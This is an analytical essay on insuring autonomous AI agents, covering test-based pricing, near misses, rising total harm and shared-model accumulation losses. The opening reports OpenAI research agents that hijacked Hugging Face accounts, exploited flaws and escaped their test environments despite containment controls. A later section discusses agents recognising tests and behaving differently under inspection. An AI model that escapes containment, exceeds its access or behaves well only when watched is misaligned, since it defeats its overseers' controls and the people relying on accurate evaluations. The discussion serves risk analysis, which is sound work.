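Another sign came as early as May, when OpenAI's agents hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and looked for weaknesses in the site, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. An insurer with access to OpenAI's internal logs, and people able to interpret them, might have raised the premium or insisted on changes, while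 one that looked only at claims would have had no reason to do either.

Testing OpenAI's products might not have helped either. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model that the company used only internally and was running with reduced safeguards. An insurer testing the version on sale would have examined a different system under different conditions.

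A questionnaire could have falsely reassured insurers. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* suggests that insurers ask whether a named person is accountable for each autonomous system and what stops agents from reaching data outside their job. OpenAI could have answered truthfully that it had controls to keep its models off the internet, but the models got around them. Asking whether those controls had ever failed would have been more useful, but OpenAI had missed some of the signs itself, so even an honest answer might have been wrong.

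The independent review that followed covered little of the period that matters most for pricing, when a warning might have changed the terms of a policy. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. For the earlier weeks, an insurer would have had to rely largely on OpenAI's own account.

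Nobody seems to have reported an insurance claim from the attack. In July, *Agentic AI attacks could drive higher cyber claim frequency, experts warn* (Snape, 2026) covered predictions that such attacks would lead to more cyber claims, but not an actual claim from this one. Months later, Stewarts discussed how the victim's and operator's policies might respond and mentioned no claim under either. A claim may have been made privately, or Hugging Face, which said it had contained the breach, may have spent less than its deductible. If it did spend less, one of the most serious AI incidents so far would add nothing to insurers' loss experience, the record of past claims they use to estimate future ones.

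If there was a claim, its size could depend on how the policy counts events. Stewarts notes that thousands of actions by agents might count as one event or many. By METR's count, about 700 agents joined the attack. Suppose it had cost the victim $5 million, with each agent causing an equal share, and the policy had a $100,000 deductible for each event. If the attack was one event, the insurer would pay $4.9 million. If each agent's part was a separate event, each would cost about $7,100, less than the deductible, so the insurer would pay nothing and the attack might not appear in the claims record.

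### Pricing from tests and near misses

Defenders of insurance reply that insurers don't have to wait for claims. Nuclear insurers estimated the rate of serious accidents better than a government study did, with very few accidents to learn from. For AI agents, Trout and colleagues propose a price built mostly from tests:

$$\text{Premium} = \frac{\text{severity} \times \text{probability} \times \text{exposure} \times \text{system} \times \text{sector} \times \text{accumulation}}{1 - \text{profit margin}}$$

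Simulations of normal work give the probability of a failure. Attempts by experts to break the agent give an upper limit on severity, and past claims for similar human mistakes help estimate the usual cost. Exposure is how much the customer uses the agent. The other terms adjust for its safeguards, the industry it works in, and the risk that one cause produces many claims at once.

The method suits the travel company's refund desk, where the insurer expects to pay $80,000 a year in claims. If the insurer takes 10 per cent off for good safeguards, makes no adjustment for the industry, adds 50 per cent for accumulation and keeps 10 per cent of the premium as its margin, the premium is $120,000.

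Simulated requests are also cheap. To measure an error rate of 1 in 10,000 to within 20 per cent, an insurer needs to observe about 96 errors, which takes about 960,000 requests. If each request costs a cent to simulate, the total is under $10,000. The insurer can repeat the test after every update, which largely solves the problem of stale data.

Tests can also help with rare failures if the insurer knows what triggers them. Suppose the bank's $100 million loss can happen only when a criminal sends the agent a convincing forged instruction, which happens once in 100,000 transfers. The insurer can skip the ordinary transfers and test the agent on 300 forgeries. If the agent passes them all, then by the rule of three its failure rate on forgeries is below 1 in 100, and its overall failure rate is below 1 in 10 million. The expected loss is then at most $10 a transfer. To show the same from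 normal use, the insurer would need records of 30 million transfers without a failure.

That estimate was possible only because someone had thought of forgeries. Trout finds that insurers generally price a danger well once they have recognised it, even with little data on how often it happens, but do badly with dangers they have not imagined. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and coped fairly well with Covid-19, while business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and took heavy losses. Before 11 September 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. If the bank's agent can also lose $100 million in a way that nobody has considered, an estimate based on 300 forged instructions does not cover that risk.

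Near misses can help fill that gap. Suppose the bank finds that its agent prepared a disastrous transfer twice in 10,000 attempts, and that a daily limit happened to block both. If about one near miss in 100 would get past the limit, the expected loss is $200 a transfer, even though the claims record is still clean. The behavior of OpenAI's agents in May was a warning of this kind. But a company that reports near misses may have to pay more for cover, so the insurer must make it more expensive not to report them. Trout and colleagues recommend lower premiums for companies that give testers deeper access.

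### If the agent recognises the test

Unlike a reactor, an AI agent might behave differently when it is being inspected. If the bank's agent can recognise some of the 300 forgeries as tests and always refuses those, those refusals don't help the insurer predict what it will do with a real forgery.

| Share of tests the agent recognises | Tests that count | Highest expected loss a transfer |
|---|---|---|
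| None | 300 | $10 |
| 90 per cent | 30 | $100 |
| All | 0 | $1,000 |

The insurer sees 300 passes in every row, so it can't tell which row applies. More tests would narrow the range in the second row but not in the third. The tests that are best at exposing rare failures may also be the easiest for the AI to recognise as tests, because real work rarely consists of one suspicious request after another.

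More realistic tests would help, as would comparing how the agent behaves in tests and in live use. Trout and colleagues want AI providers to share records of which tools an agent uses in live use and whether the agreed human checks take place. These records work well for detecting frequent misbehaviour, but if the agent misbehaves once in a million transfers, the insurer again has to wait for it to happen.

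Its safer option is to rely less on how the agent behaves. If the bank's payment system blocked the agent from sending more than $1 million without a person's approval, the highest expected loss in the last row would fall from $1,000 to $10 a transfer, provided the approver caught every bad transfer above that amount. Trout and colleagues similarly prefer defences that work by design, such as strictly separating an agent's instructions from the material it reads, over filters that a clever attacker can fool. This works only if the agent cannot get around the limit, and OpenAI's agents did get around controls meant to contain them.

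An insurer that doubted its tests would therefore have reason to require human approval where a single action could be ruinous. According to Mondaq, insurers are beginning to distinguish between supervised and fully autonomous systems. But a rival that trusted the test scores could offer the bank a lower premium without requiring human approval. If the true failure rate is 1 in a million, the bank's agent will cause a $100 million loss about once a century, so the rival will probably look like the better underwriter for decades.

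## Total harm when tasks get safer and more numerous

The bank's agent would cause a $100 million loss about once a century because it makes only 10,000 transfers a year. If 100 banks ran equally safe agents, one of them would suffer such a loss in an average year, even if every bank paid the right premium. The last premise of the argument that insurance licenses autonomy is that total harm can rise while every policy is correctly priced.

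### Tasks, failures and severity

Total expected harm is the number of tasks, *N*, times the chance that a task fails, *p*, times the average harm from a failure, *S*:

$$H = N \times p \times S$$

For the travel company's refund desk, that is 200,000 requests times 1 in 10,000 times $5,000, or $100,000 a year. If failures became five times rarer, the total would still rise when *N* times *S* grew more than fivefold, for example with three times as many tasks and failures that cost twice as much.

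The expected loss on one task is *pS*, so a per-task premium can fall while *H* rises. Growth in *S* is easier for an insurer to notice, because it raises the premium. *The Headless Firm* (2026), a theoretical paper on how AI changes companies, notes that the cost of an error depends on the value of the transaction, even if errors become rarer. If the travel company's agent moves from $5,000 holidays to $100,000 conferences while its error rate falls by 90%, the expected harm from each task doubles.

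### Counting incidents and use

Trout and colleagues tried to build an AI equivalent of deaths per mile driven. They combined public figures into one index of incidents and another of usage, and set both to 1 in 2023.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 1 | 3.77 |
| Usage | 1 | 19.26 |
| Incidents per unit of use | 100 per cent | 19.6 per cent |

Incidents grew by roughly 100 per cent a year and usage by roughly 350 per cent. Over two years, incidents per use therefore fell by about 80 per cent, while the number of incidents nearly quadrupled. Total harm would have stayed level only if the average incident had become 73 per cent less harmful.

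The incident index averages four series. One comes from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies on news reports and volunteers. Two cover misuse and harmful content that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, such as banned accounts. The fourth counts 173 lawsuits, excluding duplicates and cases about other kinds of AI. The usage index averages the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, messages to ChatGPT, the volume of text and other data that AI models processed, and business spending on the models, which counts twice to balance the consumer figures.

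Leaving out any one series puts the 2025 ratio between 11.2 and 30.9 per cent. Trout and colleagues also left out series two at a time, and the ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions. It rose sharply when they left out both the incident database and the lawsuits, leaving only the companies' own disclosures. They attribute the rise mostly to missing data for 2023. Still, the falling ratio depends on news reports and lawsuits, which miss failures that nobody publicises.

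Only one of the comparisons uses incident and usage data from the same company. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's count of harmful content and reports about it grew 5.1-fold while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the count per message fell by only about 12 per cent. The count may have grown simply because OpenAI became better at finding misuse.

Trout and colleagues acknowledge the other weaknesses. Three yearly figures are too few to establish a statistical trend. The index combines actual harm, allegations, and misuse that a company stopped in time. It mostly covers consumer incidents, although the paper is mainly about businesses, which have reason to hide their failures. They conclude only that usage is growing much faster than incidents.

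They add that counting prevented harm inflates the incident index, which makes the fall in incidents per use look smaller than it was. But the same bias would exaggerate the fourfold rise in incidents. Unreported failures would have the opposite effect, and the researchers suspect that underreporting is growing. The index is therefore better evidence that total incidents rose than that they quadrupled, and it doesn't measure how much harm those incidents did.

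### The chance of at least one disaster

With rare disasters, people may care more about whether one happens at all than about the average. If each of *N* tasks has an independent chance *p* of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^N \approx 1-e^{-Np}$$

Suppose the disaster costs $100 million.

| Tasks | Chance of disaster on each task | Expected loss per task | Total expected loss | Chance of at least one disaster |
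|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 10 million | $10 | $10 million | 9.5 per cent |
| 100 million | 1 in 100 million | $1 | $100 million | 63 per cent |
| 100 million | 1 in 1 billion | $0.10 | $10 million | 9.5 per cent |

Between the first and second rows, each task becomes ten times safer, so the expected loss per task falls by 90 per cent. The chance of a disaster nevertheless rises from 9.5 per cent to more than 50 per cent. Each task would have to become a hundred times safer to keep the chance at 9.5 per cent.

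If money can compensate for the loss, the second row may still be the best of the three. Each of the 100 million tasks only has to be worth more than the dollar of harm it is expected to cause. The last column matters more when a single disaster would cause harm that money can't repair, such as deaths. The calculation assumes that failures are independent. If many agents share a fault, disasters may be fewer but larger.

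### Are the worst incidents getting worse?

Trout and colleagues think so. They contrast the refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented with later lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots and over an AI search summary that allegedly cost a solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. They expect some of the death cases could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars each. They also cite Anthropic's Mythos models, which, with their safeguards off, can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system.

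These examples show that AI can now do more damage, but they don't show that the average incident is more harmful. The worst incident in a large group will usually be worse than the worst in a small one, even if nothing else has changed. Suppose one incident in 1,000 costs more than $100 million. The chance of seeing at least one that bad is 9.5 per cent among 100 incidents and 31 per cent among 377.

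Companies are giving agents more consequential work, which is a good reason to expect average severity to rise as well. But several of these cases are unproven, and a list of notorious incidents leaves out the thousands of small ones that determine the average. The distinction matters less for total harm, which rises with both the number of incidents and their average severity.

### A century of road deaths

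Driving has a much longer record of becoming both safer and more common. The figures through 2024 come from the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900 - 2024* (2026). Those for 2025 are projections from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026).

| Year | Miles driven in the United States | Deaths per 100 million miles | Deaths |
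|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 55 billion | 24.08 | 13,253 |
| 1972 | 1,260 billion | 4.41 | 55,600 |
| 2019 | 3,262 billion | 1.11 | 36,355 |
| 2020 | 2,904 billion | 1.34 | 39,007 |
| 2024 | 3,294 billion | 1.19 | 39,254 |
| 2025 | 3,324 billion | 1.10 | 36,640 |

From 1921 to 1972, the death rate per mile driven fell by 82 per cent, but total road deaths roughly quadrupled because Americans drove 23 times as far. The AI index shows almost the same combination after two years instead of 51.

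Deaths peaked in 1972 and were 29 per cent lower by 2024. One might assume that cars and roads began to get safer more quickly, but the death rate fell by about 3.3 per cent a year before the peak and only 2.5 per cent a year after it. The total came down because driving grew more slowly, by 1.9 per cent a year instead of 6.3. (Since 1976 the official count has included only people who die within 30 days of a crash, which accounts for a little of the later fall.)

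So premise 5 may hold only while AI usage is growing rapidly, and it can't grow by 350 per cent a year indefinitely. Once growth slows, even modest gains in reliability could reduce total harm, although on the roads this took half a century.

Changes in volume can also affect the failure rate. During the Second World War, miles driven fell by 38 per cent between 1941 and 1943, and road deaths fell by 40 per cent. In 2020, when the pandemic cut driving by 11 per cent, road deaths rose by 7 per cent because the remaining miles were more dangerous. Anyone using the formula to predict total harm therefore can't assume that *p* stays the same when *N* changes.

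### Whether cheaper cover causes the growth

Insurance would be responsible for a rise in total harm only if the premium fell and companies responded by using their agents much more. Economists call this the *rebound effect*, in which people use something more when it becomes cheaper, cancelling some of the saving. In the nineteenth century, William Stanley Jevons argued that efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal because they made steam power cheap. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, describes the hopeful version of this argument, in which cheaper AI systems spread through the economy and make everyone better off.

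In this analogy, harm corresponds to coal and a lower error rate to a more efficient engine. But the cost of harm is only part of the cost of using an agent. The insured refund desk costs the travel company a dollar a request: 60 cents for the premium, 10 cents in deductibles and 30 cents for the automated check. If errors halve, the premium and deductibles halve too, so the cost falls to 65 cents. Total errors would rise only if the company used the agent more than twice as much.

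That depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use grows when the price falls by 1 per cent. Here it would have to exceed about 1.6 for total errors to rise. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated short-run elasticities just above 1 for businesses buying access to AI models. At an elasticity of 1.1, the travel company would use its agent 61 per cent more, and errors would fall from 20 a year to 16.

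*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens (the small units of text that language models process), concludes that overall demand responds weakly to price. It also finds that people used some very cheap models for so many more tasks that total use rose. Both studies concern the price of models, not insurance. Firms may also find more uses for a cheap agent over several years than in the short run.

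Drivers seem to respond even less. A rebound of 10 per cent means that cutting the fuel cost of each mile by 10 per cent leads people to drive about 1 per cent more. In 2018, an analysis for the Trump administration attributed more than 12,000 future deaths to existing fuel-economy standards, largely because it assumed a rebound of 20 per cent. *The Rebound Effect and the Proposed Rollback of U.S. Fuel Economy Standards* (Gillingham, 2020) reviewed the research and found an estimate closer to 10 per cent more plausible, though very uncertain.

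Some evidence suggests no rebound at all. In 2009, a government programme called Cash for Clunkers paid Americans to replace cars that did 18 miles per gallon or less. *Vehicle Miles (Not) Traveled: Why Fuel Economy Requirements Don't Increase Household Driving* used this cut-off to compare Texan households just above and just below it, which were otherwise much alike, according to VoxEU's *Fuel economy requirements and household driving*.

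Cheaper premiums alone therefore seem unlikely to have caused much of the nineteenfold growth in AI usage. AI models became more capable and much cheaper over those years. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis later wrote that the price of intelligence had fallen roughly a thousandfold. A saving of 30 cents on a refund request is trivial by comparison.

The exception is a small company that won't use an agent without insurance. Buying a policy takes it from zero tasks to thousands, and an elasticity measured among existing users wouldn't capture that increase.

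### When safer tools make people careless

*Risk compensation* is a different response, in which people take less care because their equipment has become safer. A driver with better brakes might follow the car in front more closely. Moral hazard is similar, except that the driver takes less care because he is insured.

Unlike rebound, which raises *N*, risk compensation raises *p*. Suppose the visa agent gets one application in 100 wrong and the clerk catches 60 per cent of the mistakes, so one application in 250 goes out with an error. The agent then improves to one mistake in 200 applications. If the clerk comes to trust it and catches only 20 per cent of the mistakes, one application in 250 still goes out with an error.

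This effect reaches its limit when the clerk catches no mistakes at all. Once the agent itself makes fewer than one mistake in 250, travellers are better off than at the start even if she stops reading altogether. Rebound has no such limit, because a company can keep finding more tasks.

The evidence for risk compensation with AI is indirect. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. This shows how people come to rely on AI, but the report doesn't describe a comparison between more and less reliable systems. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) argues that people become less aware as automation becomes more robust. This is plausible, but the paper proposes a theory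 and doesn't measure how much awareness people lose.

### The human errors that AI replaces

A count of AI failures leaves out the failures that would have happened without AI. If the travel company's agent halves its error rate to one in 20,000 but takes on 600,000 more requests a year, its errors double from 20 to 40 a year. Whether customers are worse off depends on who handled the additional requests before. If the company's staff handled them and made one error in 10,000, they made 60 errors a year on those requests, so the combined total for staff and agent falls from 80 to 40.

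| Where the extra 600,000 requests come from | Errors before, by staff and agent | Errors after |
|---|---|---|
| Staff used to handle all of them | 80 | 40 |
| Staff used to handle 200,000, and the rest are new | 40 | 40 |
| All are new | 20 | 40 |

In the first row, the AI's errors double but the total falls by half. A newspaper that reported only the AI's errors would publish the same alarming story in all three cases.

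New requests can be worthwhile too. Each now causes 25 cents of expected harm, so it is worth handling if the benefit, after running costs, is more than 25 cents. The comparison that would decide whether the expansion was good is

$$\Delta = R\,(s + h_{\text{human}} - h_{\text{AI}}) + M\,(b - h_{\text{AI}})$$

where *R* is the number of tasks that AI takes over from people, *M* is the number of new tasks, *s* is the saving in running costs on each task it takes over, and *b* is the benefit of each new task after running costs. The two *h* terms are the expected harm per task, including harm that nobody insures. If *Δ* is positive, people gain more than they lose, though the gains may go to the company and the losses to its customers.

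In the middle row of the table, if the agent saves $1.20 on each request it takes over from staff, that part of the expansion is worth $290,000. If the new requests bring only 15 cents of benefit each, they lose $40,000. The total is still positive, so a company that looked only at the total might not notice that it should turn down the new requests.

A premium per task reflects only one of these quantities, *h* for the AI, and only the insured part of it. The travel company's insurer would charge the same 30 cents whether the request would otherwise have gone to a careless clerk, a careful clerk or nobody. The premium also doesn't depend on how many tasks other companies' agents perform.

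Defenders of pricing can reply that the insured company will make the comparison, so the insurer doesn't need to. A strictly liable company pays for its staff's mistakes as well as its AI agent's, and it knows how much the agent saves it in wages.

This reply fails when some of the harm has no price, as with the $4,000 that each stranded traveller can't recover. Unpriced harm can also make a company use AI too little. Suppose travellers get one in 50 visa applications wrong when they file their own, and the agent gets one in 500 wrong. The agent would prevent 90 per cent of the mistakes. But travellers bear the cost of their own mistakes, while the company would owe an average of $2 an application for the agent's. The company might not offer the service unless travellers know how much safer the agent is and will pay for that safety.

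Outside driving, few employers have the records of human error needed for the full comparison, and Trout and colleagues' index has no figures on human error either. Waymo's cars have roughly a tenth as many liability claims per mile as human drivers. If they replaced those drivers and kept that record, people would have to travel about ten times as far before total claims returned to their old level.

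## Losses that hit many users of one AI model at once

An insurer can plan for Waymo's crashes as long as they happen one at a time, because good and bad luck largely cancel over millions of miles. That kind of planning wouldn't work for a software update that made every car crash in one week. Companies whose agents run on the same AI model face a similar danger, which insurers call accumulation risk, where one cause may produce claims on many policies at once.

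### Why selling more policies doesn't help

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies that all use one AI model. In an ordinary year, the insurer pays an average of $100 a policy for small mistakes. In one year out of 100, the model fails at every company, and each claims $100,000. The expected cost is 99 per cent of $100 plus 1 per cent of $100,000, or $1,099 a policy each year.

If each company had an independent 1 per cent chance of losing $100,000, the expected cost would be the same, but the insurer would pay about 100 large claims every year and could budget for them. With a shared model, it typically pays none for decades and then 10,000 at once.

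Xu and colleagues write the loss on policy *i* as

$$Y_i = (1-Z)\,Y_i^{\text{ordinary}} + Z\,Y_i^{\text{shock}}$$

where *Z* is 1 if the shock happens, which has probability *q*, and 0 if it doesn't. *Z* is the same for every policy. As the insurer sells more policies, individual luck averages out, and the average loss can take only two values, the ordinary one or the shock one. Its variance (the square of the standard deviation) therefore tends to

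$$q(1-q)\left(\mathbb{E}[Y^{\text{shock}}]-\mathbb{E}[Y^{\text{ordinary}}]\right)^2$$

and not to zero. In the example that is 0.01 × 0.99 × 99,900², which gives a standard deviation of about $9,940. The table treats ordinary claims as a steady $100 a policy.

| Policies sold | Standard deviation of the average loss, separate shocks | Standard deviation of the average loss, one shared shock |
|---|---|---|
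| 1 | $9,940 | $9,940 |
| 100 | $994 | $9,940 |
| 10,000 | $99 | $9,940 |
| 1 million | $10 | $9,940 |

The business would look safe until the shock came. There is a 90 per cent chance that no shock happens in the first ten years, and in that case the insurer would estimate from its records that a policy costs $100.

### What a shared loss does to the premium

The insurer needs $1 billion to pay everyone in the bad year, but premiums of $1,099 would bring in only $11 million. The rest has to come from capital. If investors want an extra 5 per cent a year for putting their money at risk, the premium rises to about $5,800, of which $4,700 is loading. If the shocks were separate, capital of about $300 a policy would be enough in almost any year and would add only about $15 to the premium.

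A rival could hold just $100 million of capital and charge $1,200. It would win the customers and make good profits until the shock, when it could pay about 11 cents of each dollar it owed.

Premise 2 of the argument that insurance licenses autonomy is that the price falls as errors fall. This premise is much weaker for shared losses. If the shock became ten times rarer, the premium would fall only from about $5,800 to $5,000, because the insurer would still need nearly $1 billion in reserve. Halving the ordinary errors would lower it by less than $50.

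Spreading policies across different AI models does help. If the 10,000 companies were split equally among three providers whose models failed independently, one failure would cost about $334 million, and the premium would be about $2,600. (This ignores the chance of two failures in one year, which is about 1 in 3,400.)

### How many companies share a model

Trout and colleagues report that three providers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, account for more than 80 per cent of deployments. This figure may measure spending rather than the number of agents, because elsewhere in the paper they describe it as a share of the market, and one of the two sources they cite for it is also their source for business spending. They also say that nobody systematically tracks the share of agents that rely on the same three providers.

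A high combined share also doesn't show how much depends on any one provider. Trout and colleagues add that each provider runs several families of models, which fail in different ways, and that most developers keep a backup from a second provider. But the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re fears that developers who chase the same benchmark scores will erase useful differences between their systems, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*.

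Kevin Kalinich of Aon, one of Trout's co-authors, told the Financial Times that the industry could handle a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 linked claims from one AI provider's error, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Whether the linked claims would exceed the single loss depends on their size as well as their number. Ten thousand claims of $40,000 would also total $400 million, but at $1 million each they would total $10 billion, and insurers that had looked at each policy separately might not have noticed that they were exposed to that much.

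### How one cause could reach everyone

| Shared cause | Nearest example so far | Would a second AI provider help? |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty model update | In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more flattering, then reversed the change a week later | Yes, if somebody notices the fault |
| Outage or withdrawal | In June 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 went off the market after three days | Yes |
| Shared vulnerability | Researchers have shown malicious instructions that spread from agent to agent | Not if both providers' models are vulnerable |
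| Interacting agents | In 2023 Bing Chat picked up social media posts about its own "evil" persona, which made the persona easier to bring out | Probably not |
| Court ruling | Unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped to bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s | No |

Most of these examples come from Trout and colleagues, and none of the AI ones produced a catastrophic loss. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, describes the withdrawal of Fable 5 as the first time the American government directly forced the shutdown of a consumer AI model. Few businesses could have come to depend on the model in the three days before it was withdrawn, and it returned on 1 July. Withdrawing a model that companies had used for a year would disrupt them much more.

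A backup works best against an outage, because everyone can see one. An outage would also cost the travel company little. If its refund agent stopped for a day, the roughly 550 requests it handles would wait or go to staff. But if a faulty update led the agent to make a false $5,000 promise in one request out of ten, the company would lose about $275,000 in a day. It wouldn't switch to its backup, because the agent would appear to be working.

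Shared vulnerabilities are harder to contain because they can affect more than one provider. For example, almost all agents may use the same protocol to connect to other software. Trout and colleagues are somewhat reassured that developers rebuild these systems often, which gives a hidden flaw less time to cause losses than asbestos had.

Interacting AI agents could cause losses even if each worked as its owner intended. Trading programs have caused sudden market crashes by reacting to one another's sales. Trout and colleagues think at most fifty people worldwide study such failures among AI agents full time.

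A court ruling can create thousands of claims without any new mistake. The visa company's terms limit its liability to $1,000 for each traveller turned away at the border. If a court voided such terms and held companies liable for the full $5,000, every similar claim would grow fivefold, including claims on policies that insurers had already sold.

### The CrowdStrike outage

The best guide so far to the scale of such an event is the CrowdStrike outage, which did not involve AI. On 19 July 2024 the security company sent out a faulty software update that crashed its customers' computers, grounding planes and closing businesses. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimated that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* attributes $1.94 billion of that total to health care, $1.15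 billion to finance and $860 million to airlines.

Parametrix expected cyber policies to cover only 10 to 20 per cent of this loss, or $540 million to $1.08 billion, because many companies had agreed to bear large first losses themselves and had bought low limits. Fortune (2024) reports that coverage was also limited because the outage was short and began with a mistake rather than an attack.

CyberCube, which models cyber risk, estimated that the CrowdStrike outage caused $400 million to $1.5 billion in insured losses worldwide, or roughly 3 to 10 per cent of a year's cyber premiums. That might have been the largest insured loss in cyber insurance history, but CyberCube said it was far smaller than the extreme scenarios that insurers already modelled. Insurance Insider US reported in *The legacy of CrowdStrike’s outage, one year on* that people in the industry later called the financial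 effect negligible and the event a "close call".

The insurers did well partly because their policies left customers to bear much of the loss. If cyber policies had covered the whole $5.4 billion, claims from those companies alone would have equalled 36 per cent of a year's premiums. Delta Air Lines, which put its own loss at $500 million, hired a lawyer to seek compensation from CrowdStrike and Microsoft.

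Cloud outages have been similarly mild for insurers. Insurance Post's *CyberCube expects AWS outage to have ‘moderate’ insurance impact* puts the insured loss from an Amazon Web Services outage at $38 million to $581 million, probably near the low end.

AI failures may be harder to undo than other cyber failures. Actuarial Review cites the argument that losses from cyber disasters are naturally limited because people can usually restore their systems, but suggests that this argument may not hold as well for language models. For example, if an agent sends money to criminals, its owner may not be able to recover the money even after restoring the system.

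### Classical tests of insurability

In 1982 Berliner set out eight criteria for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. Leung and colleagues condense them to six and apply them to AI.

| Criterion | False answers from one company's agent | Failure of a model that many companies share |
|---|---|---|
| The loss happens by chance | Met | Met |
| Insurers can estimate its probability and size | Met | Partly met |
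| One policyholder's loss is independent of another's | Met | Not met |
| The largest possible loss has a bound | Met | Not met |
| Insurers can charge a premium that buyers will pay | Met | Not met |
| Cover doesn't invite deliberate or careless losses | Met | Met |

They think many users sharing one model is the only truly new problem for insurers among the 55 AI threats they studied. A hurricane also hits many policyholders at once, but insurers can measure its wind speed and can spread their risk by insuring houses in both Florida and Japan. Bolivar writes in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* that a model's failure has no geographical boundary.

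Three of Leung and colleagues' verdicts seem too simple. Every policy has a limit, so an insurer with 10,000 policies of $1 million each can't lose more than $10 billion, though that may be too much to hold in reserve. The $5,800 premium may also be less prohibitive than they suggest. A reinsurer that covers a hurricane, an earthquake and an AI failure, each costing $1 billion once in 100 years, can hold roughly the same $1 billion against all three, which would bring the premium down to about $2,600. Some companies might pay that to avoid ruin. Full cover would also weaken customers' reasons to keep a backup or have someone check the agent's work. Leung and colleagues discount this carelessness because customers don't control the AI provider, but both precautions are up to the customer.

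### Models and stress scenarios in 2026

Even a reinsurer willing to hold the capital would need a rough estimate of how likely the failure is and how many of its customers would claim. Nobody seems to have published an AI accumulation model that provides these estimates.

In September, CyberCube (2026) released a framework by Laux and colleagues that sorts AI losses into six families of events. One family covers supply-chain failures, such as a corrupted model, a flawed connector or a withdrawn service. The framework doesn't assign probabilities or dollar amounts to any of the six families. Part of the difficulty, according to Laux and colleagues, is that an insurer scanning a company from outside can tell that it uses Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but not what for. A company that drafts emails with Claude and one that moves money with it would look the same.

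In a survey, the Lloyd's Market Association asked insurers to rate loss scenarios by line of business, assuming the losses were covered. The insurers saw considerable potential for losses in professional services and rated a product recall scenario "minimal". An insurer can't use these opinions about how bad losses in each line could be to work out how much it would owe if several lines had losses at once.

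Trout and colleagues illustrate the stakes with the largest figure in circulation, about $100 billion in direct losses from one severe AI event. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* rightly calls this a risk scenario, not a forecast.

Trout and colleagues want modelling firms to produce proper scenarios with estimates of the worst loss in 100 or 250 years, as they already do for cyberattacks. CyberCube has urged modellers to include AI providers as shared points of failure. Such estimates would help, but a failure with a 1 in 300 chance each year could still bankrupt an insurer without affecting its 250-year figure.

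### What insurers leave out

Without models of this risk, insurers mostly avoid covering losses that many users share. Trout and colleagues describe two "blunt (but effective)" methods: excluding large outages at AI providers and keeping policy limits in the tens of millions of dollars. These methods are separate from the general AI exclusions, because a policy can cover an agent's everyday mistakes and still exclude a failure that begins with its provider.

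In the example, full cover costs $5,800, but a policy that pays up to $10,000 for a shared failure costs about $670, and one that covers only ordinary mistakes costs about $100 before administrative costs.

The exclusions may not work this neatly. An exclusion for outages wouldn't apply to an update that quietly made agents worse. A broader exclusion for any failure at the provider would apply, but the insurer would have to show that the provider, not the customer's own settings, caused the loss. Trout and colleagues warn that insurers can't enforce such an exclusion without good logs.

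Munich Re limits what it will pay under each aiSure guarantee. It also requires regular reports, so it may notice early if many customers' models start to fail together. Leung and colleagues think these features help Munich Re but don't solve the problem for the market. They found no publicly offered product that covers the combined loss.

AI providers seldom accept the loss either. According to Gallagher Re, their contracts often limit what they owe, so the loss stays with the companies that use their models. If those companies can't pay, it falls on their customers. The provider is best placed to prevent a bad update, yet it may pay very little of the loss one causes.

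### Whether the exclusion restrains autonomy

An exclusion for provider failures, like any other exclusion, restrains only companies that know about it and could pay for the loss. Suppose human review costs each company $800 a year and would prevent the $100,000 shared loss but not ordinary losses.

| Who bears the shared loss | Annual cost without review | Saving from review | Does the company pay for review? |
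|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer, which charges the full price | $5,800 | $5,700 | Yes |
| Company that can afford the loss | $1,100 | $1,000 | Yes |
| Company with only $20,000 to lose | $300 | $200 | No |
| Insurer that hasn't noticed the risk | $100 | $0 | No |

The second row supports defenders of pricing, and the third supports the critics. For $100, the weaker company can tell its clients that it has AI insurance, but in a shared failure each such company would leave $80,000 unpaid. With 10,000 such companies, customers would lose $800 million. The last row shows what happens under silent cover.

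Leung and colleagues expect insurers to write more exclusions and lower limits for provider failures before anyone builds a larger scheme. They accept that they would be wrong about the danger if a major provider failed, many companies lost money, and the insurance market carried on as usual. The CrowdStrike outage suggests that this test could mislead, because insurers may carry on as usual when their customers are bearing the loss.

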